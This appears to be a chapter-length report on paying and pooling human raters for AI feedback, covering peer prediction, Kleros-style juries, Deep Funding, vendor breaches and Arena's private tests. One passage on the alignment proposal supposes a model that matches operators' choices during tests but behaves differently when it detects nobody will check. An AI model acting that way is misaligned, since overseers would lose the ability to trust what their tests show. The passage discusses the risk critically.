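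Experiments with these payments have had mixed results. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling*, John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) surveyed over 2,000 psychologists and told some that a donation to charity would depend on their truth-serum score. In that group, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of those without the incentive. The psychologists didn't have to work out the scoring formula, so the result may show only that people are franker when told that honesty will be rewarded.

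*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested a different peer prediction rule in a repeated online game, where players could learn what earned the most. The players coordinated on answers that carried no information. In a version without peer prediction, most players were consistently truthful. For a simple task that people would do honestly anyway, a clever payment rule may therefore make the answers worse.

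*Carrot and Stick* (2024), by Yiling Chen, Shi Feng and Fang-Yi Yu, adapts peer prediction to the comparisons used in RLHF. Its method needs only one comparison from each person and no predictions. Suppose a rater says that A beats B. Another rater compares a third response, C, with B, and another compares C with A. The first rater gets a bonus if C beats B and pays an equal penalty if C beats A. If A really is better than B, C should beat B more often than it beats A. If C beats B 62% of the time and A 38% of the time, saying "A" earns 24% of the bonus on average, and saying "B" loses the same amount.

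The proof assumes that raters know nothing about which response is more popular except what they can infer from their own reaction. A rater who prefers B but knows that most people prefer A still has a reason to say A. In tests of the rule on existing data, including people's rankings of types of sushi, honest answers generally earned more than uninformed ones. Nobody in those datasets was answering to earn the payment, so the tests can't show whether raters would find a way around the rule.

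### Distilled human judgement

Jurors still have to judge every question under either kind of payment. Distilled human judgement reduces that work. For example, a teacher might have 1,000 assignments but only enough time to grade 100. Several AI models grade all 1,000 without being told which ones the teacher has graded. The teacher then uses the model whose grades are closest to their own on the 100 to supply grades for the other 900.

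A reward model also extends a few human judgements to many new cases. Here, though, anyone can enter a model, and the human judgements are mainly a hidden test for choosing among the entries. At the $31 wage from the earlier budget, three raters could judge 500 comparisons for $3,875, compared with $77,500 for 10,000. With those 500, the organiser could measure each model's agreement with the raters to within about 4 percentage points. The organiser would also have to pay prizes to the model builders.

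Deep Funding uses this scheme to divide donations among the open-source projects on which Ethereum depends. The first round covered about 4,300 code repositories. Jurors answered questions such as whether project A or project B was more important to project C, and by what factor. The models assigned a weight to every link between projects, and a combination of the most accurate models determined how over $170,000 was distributed. The models' builders shared a separate $30,000 prize pool according to how much each model contributed to the combination.

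If a juror says that A is worth $m$ times as much as B, and a model gives them weights $w_A$ and $w_B$, the error is

$$\left(\ln \frac{w_A}{w_B} - \ln m\right)^2$$

If a juror answers 5 and the model predicts 1.8, the error is about 1.0. If a juror answers 999 and the model predicts 10, the error is 21, so one extreme answer can count as much as twenty ordinary disagreements. In *Deep Funding*, Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta chose the Huber loss for a newer version, which grows more slowly for large errors. With a typical setting, the extreme answer would count about eight times as much as the ordinary one.

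They also wanted to stop builders from entering many models and collecting a prize for whichever did best. Suppose a builder enters 20 models that each agree with jurors 60% of the time, with independent errors. On 100 test comparisons, the luckiest of the 20 will score about 69%, even though all 20 are equally good.

Their solution is a prediction market. Traders, who may be AI models, buy and sell shares whose payout depends on the weight a jury would give a project. Traders gain nothing by splitting the same money across ten accounts. For some of the weights, the jury checks only a random sample. Traders don't know in advance which ones it will check, so they have to price them all carefully.

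Yeung and colleagues expect the market to smooth out random differences between jurors. They also suggest hiding the jurors' identities, so that traders can't bet on a known juror's bias. This protects against individual quirks but not tendencies that most jurors share. If past verdicts show that jurors usually exaggerate, a trader can profit by exaggerating too, and the market price will include the error.

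### What Deep Funding's jurors did

Deep Funding's jurors did exaggerate the differences in value between projects. *Lessons from Building Verdict*, an account by the developer of Deep Funding's new jury software, analyses about 650 comparisons that 45 jurors made over roughly nine months. In the median comparison, the juror judged one project to be worth 5 times as much as the other. When the developer fitted a single set of weights to all the comparisons, the median ratio was only 1.8. Jurors also disagreed 40% of the time about which project was more valuable.

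One juror rated Solidity, a programming language, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. After the fitting, Solidity was due to receive about a quarter of all the money. The juror may not have intended that, and the interface gave no way to see the effect of an answer.

The new software, Verdict, let jurors choose some of the projects they judged and skip comparisons. It also showed them AI summaries of each project, the feature they praised most. Some questions that seemed sensible did not work. Jurors disliked naming the least valuable project, and they found it harder to pick a project similar in value to a given one than to compare two that the software had chosen.

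The software showed maintainers a list of the libraries their project uses, with weights that an AI had already filled in. They typically corrected four to seven entries instead of filling in 70 from scratch. Even then, almost all of these judgements were made with an organiser sitting beside the maintainer or on a call with them.

Better software didn't solve the problem of motivation. Verdict's public launch attracted plenty of visitors, but about three months of collection produced only around 50 logins and 20 jurors who finished. Most of the data came from people the organisers had contacted personally. *Lessons from Building Verdict* therefore recommends that a project should receive money only if someone connected with it completes the evaluation. That would bring in people who know the software well, but they would be judging projects competing with their own for the same funds. Paying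 a flat fee to experts with no project in the round would avoid this conflict but add to the cost.

Verdict also showed jurors which project an AI model preferred in each comparison, by what factor and why. The developer had instructed that model to depart from an existing set of weights less than 10% of the time. If jurors follow the suggestions, a competing model can score well by imitating them, and the human check becomes partly a check of one AI model against another. The organisers could measure the suggestions' influence by hiding them from a random half of jurors.

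### The proposal for AI alignment

Supporters of distilled human judgement have also proposed using it to keep AI systems aligned with their users. A company would let many models compete to predict its executives' decisions about budgets, staff and promotions, instead of depending on one model. The executives would make some of the decisions themselves. The models that best matched those decisions would handle the rest, and models that predicted badly would lose their influence.

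Competition would make it easier to replace a bad model, and regular human decisions would provide fresh tests. But the decisions the executives made themselves would need to be a random sample of all decisions. If they kept only the important ones, or only the easy ones, a model could earn trust on those and still handle the rest badly.

Accurate prediction is also different from good intentions. The proposal cites a definition under which an AI system is aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. A model might predict the operator's choices perfectly during a test but behave differently when it detects that nobody will check. It would also copy the executives' mistakes, because a contest that rewards models for matching human verdicts doesn't reward them for correcting those verdicts.

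### Collusion and fake accounts

A scheme with open membership has to withstand people who work together, and paying jurors for voting with the majority leaves it open to bribery. Suppose jurors who vote for the winner earn $10 and the others lose $20. An attacker who wants B to win promises $31 to anyone who votes for B, payable only if B loses. If A wins, a juror who voted for B makes $11, which is $1 more than a juror who voted for A. If B wins, the B voter earns $10 and the A voter loses $20. Voting for B is therefore better in both cases. If every juror reasons this way, B wins and the attacker pays nothing.

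The attacker needs enough money to make the promise believable. Lesaege and colleagues point to appeals, the large reward for a lone dissenter, and an experiment with this kind of bribe on an early version of Kleros. An ordinary bribe quickly becomes expensive, because four appeals expand a panel from three jurors to 63. Someone with more than half of the tokens could still control the final court. As a last resort, the designers propose splitting Kleros into two versions, so honest users can leave the attacker with tokens nobody wants.

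Jurors can also coordinate without agreeing to do so. If many of them use the same chatbot, its verdict is an obvious guess at what the majority will say, so paying jurors to match the majority would reward them for copying the chatbot. The truth serum offers some protection if everyone expects the copying, because the chatbot's answer is then no more common than predicted.

Kleros and UMA deal with fake accounts by tying influence to money. Splitting a deposit among ten accounts doesn't increase the owner's chance of selection or number of votes, but richer participants have more influence. For some courts, Kleros planned to require jurors to be on a register of verified people and give each juror one vote. Disputes about who is a real person would go to other Kleros courts, which would still select jurors by their deposits.

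Peer prediction has no such protection unless the organiser adds it. In the earlier example, suppose a tenth of the accounts are fakes that predict 1% for A instead of 25%. If their own answers leave A's share at 40%, the score for choosing A rises from 0.47 to 0.79. The fakes get very low prediction scores, but this costs their owner nothing if the organiser can't collect money from the accounts.

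### Choosing between the schemes

| | Schelling-point voting | Peer prediction | Distilled human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A panel for each question, and more for appeals | Several answers per question, plus predictions in the truth serum | Human verdicts on a sample, plus prizes or trading funds |
| Collusion | Bribes and large token holders | Groups can agree on empty answers or false predictions | Builders can influence jurors or learn their biases |
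| Fake accounts | Deposits limit them, but favour the rich | Need identity checks or deposits | Many entries can win by luck unless builders stake money |
| Minority views | Pays people to hide them | Can reward them if they are more common than expected | Survive only if the jury and the scoring preserve them |
| No settled answer | Returns the answer that people expect to win | Reports opinions but can't say which should decide | Predicts what this jury would say |

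Schelling-point voting suits questions with a clear answer that anyone can check, such as whether a website has the pages that a contract requires. It is a poor way to collect preferences because, like Dawid-Skene weighting, it treats a consistent minority as wrong. It also gives people in that minority a reason to stop reporting their view. UMA lets voters answer "unknown or 50/50", but they earn money for that answer only if enough others choose it too.

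For preferences, a flat fee is probably safer than any of these payment rules, provided the service checks identities and repeats some items to test consistency. The service could still ask raters to predict what share of people will agree with them, without tying their pay to the prediction. The question takes a few seconds to answer and could reveal a mistake that most raters share. Distilled human judgement could then extend the results to more cases, if the models have to predict how the jury's votes will split instead of naming a winner.

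## Could many labs share one judgement protocol?

Getting careful, honest answers from people is expensive, and labs often pay for similar answers. They could split the cost by sharing raters, instructions along with quality checks, finished datasets, or live verdicts on new responses. People have tried each of these separately, but no public example combines all four.

| What labs share | What each lab still does itself | Closest example |
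|---|---|---|
| Raters | Writes the questions and keeps the answers | Vendors such as Mercor and Scale AI |
| Instructions and checks | Hires raters and keeps the answers | NVIDIA's guidelines, which two vendors used |
| Finished datasets | Collects judgements on its own new models | HelpSteer3-Preference |
| Live verdicts | Decides how to use the results | Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena |

### The company that two founders decided not to start

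*High-quality human data*, a proposal for a new startup, argued for a service that many researchers could use. Most plans for aligning advanced AI need careful human judgements about complicated material, such as whether a critique of an argument is good. Some research teams were managing their own contractors because existing vendors didn't fully meet their needs. A company that cared more about quality than price could take over that work and prepare to supply many reliable judgements quickly in an emergency.

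In 2022 two recent graduates spent about half the summer finding out whether to start this company. They interviewed around 15 alignment researchers, most of whom used human data. They planned concrete, factual questions to avoid eliciting polite enthusiasm.

The researchers did find the work a burden. One person at OpenAI estimated that data collection took about 60% of the team's effort on WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that browsed the web to answer questions. Another researcher had recently spent a month writing test items, screening raters and revising instructions. That researcher's team would have paid about three times what it was paying for much better judgements, but it hadn't yet tried Surge AI, the vendor that interviewees mentioned most favourably.

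None of the labs described data collection as an urgent problem that they would work very hard to fix. OpenAI and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had both used Surge and were fairly satisfied. Redwood thought most of the difficulty came from working with people at all, because they are slower and messier than code. Researchers at OpenAI said that improving quality further would take their own time, not just money. One said that explaining an idea reliably was often more work than carrying it out.

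Researchers also didn't want to hand over the whole job. They considered it part of the research to try some instructions, look at what raters produced and change the question. An outside company could recruit people and build the interface, but a new member of the research team might be better at the rest. The founders gave up the idea. They expected even an unusually successful version to have only about ten staff after five years.

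Fifteen interviews with alignment researchers can't show what product teams wanted, and demand from those teams has since grown enormously. Scale AI, a data vendor founded in 2016, had revenue of $870 million in 2024, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025). *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor was discussing a $20 billion valuation in July 2026, twice its valuation nine months earlier.

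This growth doesn't show that the founders were wrong, because commercial vendors took the business. Sampura Research now has philanthropic funding, but it plans to build judges and a leaderboard, not to supply raters. The founders' point about iteration still seems right. Their judgement about backup vendors has aged less well. They gave little weight to having one because they guessed that the best vendor had only about a 10% chance of disappearing. They didn't discuss what would happen if a customer's competitor bought half of a vendor.

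### Raters who work for competing labs

Labs share raters whenever they use the same vendor. In June 2025, Scale's customers included Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI and Meta. Meta then agreed to invest $14.3 billion for 49% of the company and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. According to Fortune (2025), Wang was to stay on Scale's board.

Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave within days. Reuters reported that Google had spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, roughly 17% of Scale's revenue, and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. Microsoft and xAI were also backing away. Customers often gave Scale proprietary data and unreleased products to label, and sources said Meta's rivals feared exposing their research plans. A competitor can tell from the prompts alone which skills a lab is trying to improve.

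OpenAI's reasons were less clear. Its chief financial officer first said it would keep working with Scale. Days later, a spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI was phasing the work out (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). The spokesperson said OpenAI had begun doing so before Meta's investment, because it needed more specialised expertise than Scale could offer. Meta's stake may therefore have mattered less to OpenAI than it did to Google.

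Alternatives were plentiful, as the founders had said, and other vendors gained immediately. The chief executive of Handshake, which recruits people with doctorates and other experts, told Reuters that demand had tripled overnight. Mercor's chief executive said that many labs now wanted to hire raters directly to keep their data secure. Both companies benefit from saying so, but Google had spent more than a year trying to spread its work across more vendors, and sources said its contracts allowed a quick exit.

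Vendors can also leak their customers' confidential information by accident. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files Through ‘Incredibly Janky’ Document* describes a Business Insider investigation that found Scale had managed work for Google, Meta and xAI in public Google Docs. Anyone with a link could read them, and some were editable. Reporters reviewed 85 documents, which ran to thousands of pages and included at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google projects.

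The more serious incident began in spring 2026, when attackers published a malicious version of LiteLLM, an open-source library. Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reported that Mercor was one of thousands of companies affected. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that the breach may have exposed labs' training methods, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating. Meta confirmed that it had paused its work with Mercor.

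The breach also exposed the raters. By late April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions. According to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), the plaintiffs say the breach revealed recordings of contractors' job interviews, their facial biometric data and screenshots of their computers. Some also accuse Mercor of training clients' models on material that may belong to other companies. Mercor strongly disputes the claims.

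In July, Dina still counted OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among Mercor's customers. Labs may tolerate a leak more readily than ownership by a rival. But two cases are thin evidence, and Mercor's experts may be harder to replace.

### One set of instructions, two vendors

Sharing instructions seems easier, because a lab can use a rival's definition of "helpful" without sending its model anywhere. OpenAI published much of what it told InstructGPT's raters. But two groups of raters may apply different standards even with identical instructions.

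NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset is a useful test of a shared protocol because two vendors received the same guidelines, which Wang and colleagues had adapted from their previous dataset. Scale managed the raters for general, scientific and coding tasks, while Translated managed those for tasks in languages other than English. Scale's raters most often called one response "better", the middle of three strengths of preference. Translated's raters gave more hedged answers, and their combined verdicts clustered around a tie.

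Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger verdicts. Or the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that the responses really were closer in quality. The data can't separate these explanations because the two vendors judged different tasks. Having both vendors judge the same few hundred pairs would make it possible to separate them.

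In the weighted loss that worked best in NVIDIA's earlier experiment, a "better" verdict counts twice as much as a "slightly better" one. If the two groups of raters saw the same differences but one described them more strongly, that group would have up to twice the influence on training.

A second difficulty is that labs want their products to behave differently. One lab may want its assistant to discuss drug doses with nurses, while another may want its assistant to send everyone to a doctor. They can still share the facts those decisions depend on. For the ibuprofen answers, a shared panel could report that A omits the signs of bleeding and that B recommends aspirin. Each lab would then apply its own rubric weights, so two labs could prefer different answers based on the same marks.

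### Public datasets

A published dataset lets a lab use other people's judgements without revealing anything about its own models. HelpSteer3-Preference contains 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. About 46% cover general tasks, 22% code, 20% languages other than English and 12% science. Wang and colleagues used it to train reward models that scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two tests of how well models judge responses. Both scores were roughly ten points above the best previously reported.

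If four people spent five minutes on each comparison at $31 an hour, the wages would come to about $420,000, not counting the comparisons that the team discarded. Ten labs could split that cost and pay $42,000 each. NVIDIA has already paid for these comparisons, and its licence allows commercial use.

Licensing can be a problem for other datasets. OpenAI's terms may limit commercial use of datasets that GPT-4 labelled. NVIDIA chose models whose licences allowed reuse, and it needed a contract with Mistral to publish responses from two Mistral models.

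The comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference are also getting old. The responses came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, so the judgements reflect the mistakes those models made rather than the mistakes a model in training now would make. The dataset is good for starting a reward model or practising the whole process, but a lab with a strong new model will still need to buy its own comparisons.

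The researchers also removed prompts and responses that might be unsafe, including harmful, illegal and biased content. That is sensible for a public dataset, but it leaves out many of the cases in which labs have to decide when a model should refuse. A lab using this dataset would still have to set its own product policy, and would be free to do so.

*The future of open human feedback* (Don-Yehiya and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people use specialised models and contribute feedback to an open pool, which developers would use to improve those models. This would keep public data up to date, but feedback from users brings its own biases, as OpenAI found with the GPT-4o update.

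### Arena's live votes

Arena comes closest to giving many labs live verdicts from the same people. It started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads responses from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site uses the Bradley-Terry statistical model to combine the votes into a score for each AI model. In January 2026, LMArena (2026), as the company was then called, claimed more than 5 million monthly users and 60 million conversations a month.

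It is only partly a human judgement oracle, because visitors select themselves, write their own questions and don't have to follow a rubric. But a lab doesn't have to recruit anyone and can get votes on unreleased models.

Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, explains how these private tests work. Arena gives the unreleased model an anonymous label, collects at least 1,000 votes unless the lab withdraws the model first, and then shares the results privately with the lab. It also removes personal and sensitive information from the test conversations and shares the data to help the lab improve its model. A public dataset can't provide such up-to-date feedback, so unequal access to the tests could give some labs an advantage in training.

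Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that access was very unequal. They examined data on 2 million votes and 243 models from 42 providers. Meta tested 27 private variants in a single month before the release of Llama 4. Google received an estimated 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%. Either company's models could appear in up to 34% of a day's votes, about ten times the highest rate for the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit.

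Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than proprietary ones. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It also said that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, and that it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience.

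One disagreement between LMArena and Singh and colleagues is mostly about definitions. LMArena objected to a claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard; LMArena put the figure at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues estimated that fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data and models with only open weights another 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

### How much a lab can gain from private tests

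Suppose a lab submits many copies of the same model and publishes only the highest score. If the model wins about half of its $n$ votes, the standard error of its score in Elo points is roughly

$$\frac{400}{\ln 10} \times \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}} \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 1,000 votes, the standard error is 11 points. The highest-scoring of 27 copies will on average score about two standard errors, or 22 points, too high. A model that really was 22 points better than the original would win 53% of votes against it instead of 50%.

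LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points for the best of 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The formula gives 14, so LMArena's estimate is plausible. LMArena pointed out that a claimed gain of over 100 points came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen the spread of scores. Luck alone therefore doesn't seem to produce huge gains, and new votes after the release will gradually remove any gains that luck does produce.

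Labs can try variants with different personalities, rather than identical copies, and keep the one that visitors like best. The Decoder quotes Arena's team as calling this "a positive thing" if it helps models suit millions of people. The benefit depends on whether people vote for the better answer, and two studies give reasons to doubt that they do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that Arena's voters rewarded misplaced agreement, and Wen and colleagues found that training on Arena votes made wrong answers more convincing.

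Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 in Arena that it had customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made this clearer. Arena released more than 2,000 of the model's contests for public review and added the downloadable version.

Conversation data may also help a lab do well on similar questions. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a training mixture from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. The result does suggest that labs with more Arena data can prepare better for Arena's kind of prompt, but it doesn't show how much their scores would rise.

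Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena had adopted some of them by April 2026.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score permanently, including those of private variants | Publishes scores once testing of a public model begins, but keeps results for unreleased models private |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at once | Allows multiple variants, subject to capacity |
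| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | Sets no such quota |
| Choose pairs that reduce uncertainty fastest | Usually gives public models equal chances, but may show new and leading ones more often |
| List every retired model | Keeps a public list of models retired from voting |

If a model was tested privately, Arena also marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. This removes most of the luck from the score, but it does little about a lab that has learned what Arena's voters like.

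LMArena also has a conflict of interest, because it earns money by selling evaluations to AI labs and other businesses. It says OpenAI, Google and xAI are among the labs that use its evaluations, and by December 2025 its sales were running at over $30 million a year. Outsiders can check its calculations because it publishes its ranking code and part of its data, but they have no way to verify who received which private tests.

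### What labs would gain and lose

The savings depend on how long a judgement stays useful. Suppose ten labs want 200 hard medical test items, each answered by 15 doctors. At the $30 per answer from the ibuprofen query, the answers would cost $90,000, or $9,000 per lab if the labs split the cost equally. They could use the items until the answers leaked or medical advice changed. But a comparison of two responses from one lab's unfinished model is useful mainly to that lab, and sharing it would show rivals what the model can do.

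Common test items would also make labs' published agreement rates easier to compare, since those rates come from different material. If two labs mixed the same 200 pairs into their raters' work, an outside auditor could compare the raters directly. The labs would have to reveal only the raters' answers on those pairs, not their private prompts.

The strongest reason not to share everything is that every lab's model could learn the same mistakes. Suppose five labs collect their own judgements, and each has a 20% chance of recruiting raters who overlook a certain danger. If the chances are independent, all five models will learn the mistake only about 0.03% of the time. With one shared set of judgements, they will all learn it 20% of the time. The average number of faulty models is one in both cases. But when only one model is wrong, a user who asks a second assistant will probably get a better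 answer, and researchers who compare the models may discover the problem.

Labs aren't fully independent now. They use the same vendors, and some train on the same public data or with the same AI judges. A common protocol would increase that overlap unless it sent some items to several separately recruited groups.

Raters might benefit from a shared protocol. They could take one qualifying test instead of repeating similar ones for every project, and the protocol could require hourly pay and notice before a project ends. Pooling demand from several labs doesn't guarantee steady work, though. Mercor was serving several labs when one of its writers lost a project two days after starting. Labs that set wages together could also push them down and might break competition law, so it would be safer for an independent body to set a minimum.

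Someone would still have to choose the population of raters, and that choice matters more as more labs join. Users can switch to another assistant if one company's raters dislike blunt answers, but if every company buys verdicts from the same panel, that panel's taste could become hard to avoid. Paying raters to match the majority would make this worse. A shared service should report results separately for each population and require labs to state which ones they used.

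Labs could therefore best share test items, methods for checking raters, and judgements about facts. Older comparisons are worth publishing once the models in them are no longer secret. Live verdicts are more useful for evaluating finished models than for training new ones, because labs that train on them will start making models that please the same voters. Each lab should keep collecting its own judgements on its newest models and policy choices.

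### A checklist for sharing

1. Decide whether the question concerns a fact or a product policy. Share answers about facts, and let each lab set its own policy.
2. Estimate how long the answer will remain useful. If it will be out of date when the next model arrives, sharing probably isn't worth the trouble.
3. Ask what a competitor could learn from the prompts, responses and instructions. Remove anything about unreleased models or wait until after the release.
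4. Find out who owns the service and who pays for it. The contract should let a lab leave quickly and have its data deleted if a rival buys a stake.
5. Give every lab the same limits on private tests and the same access to data, and publish how much each one used.
6. Before relying on shared instructions, have raters from each vendor judge the same few hundred items.
7. Send a random sample of shared items to a separately recruited group. If the groups disagree, find out why before anyone trains on the answers.
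8. Collect as little personal data about raters as possible, tell them who will see it, and set minimum terms for pay and notice.
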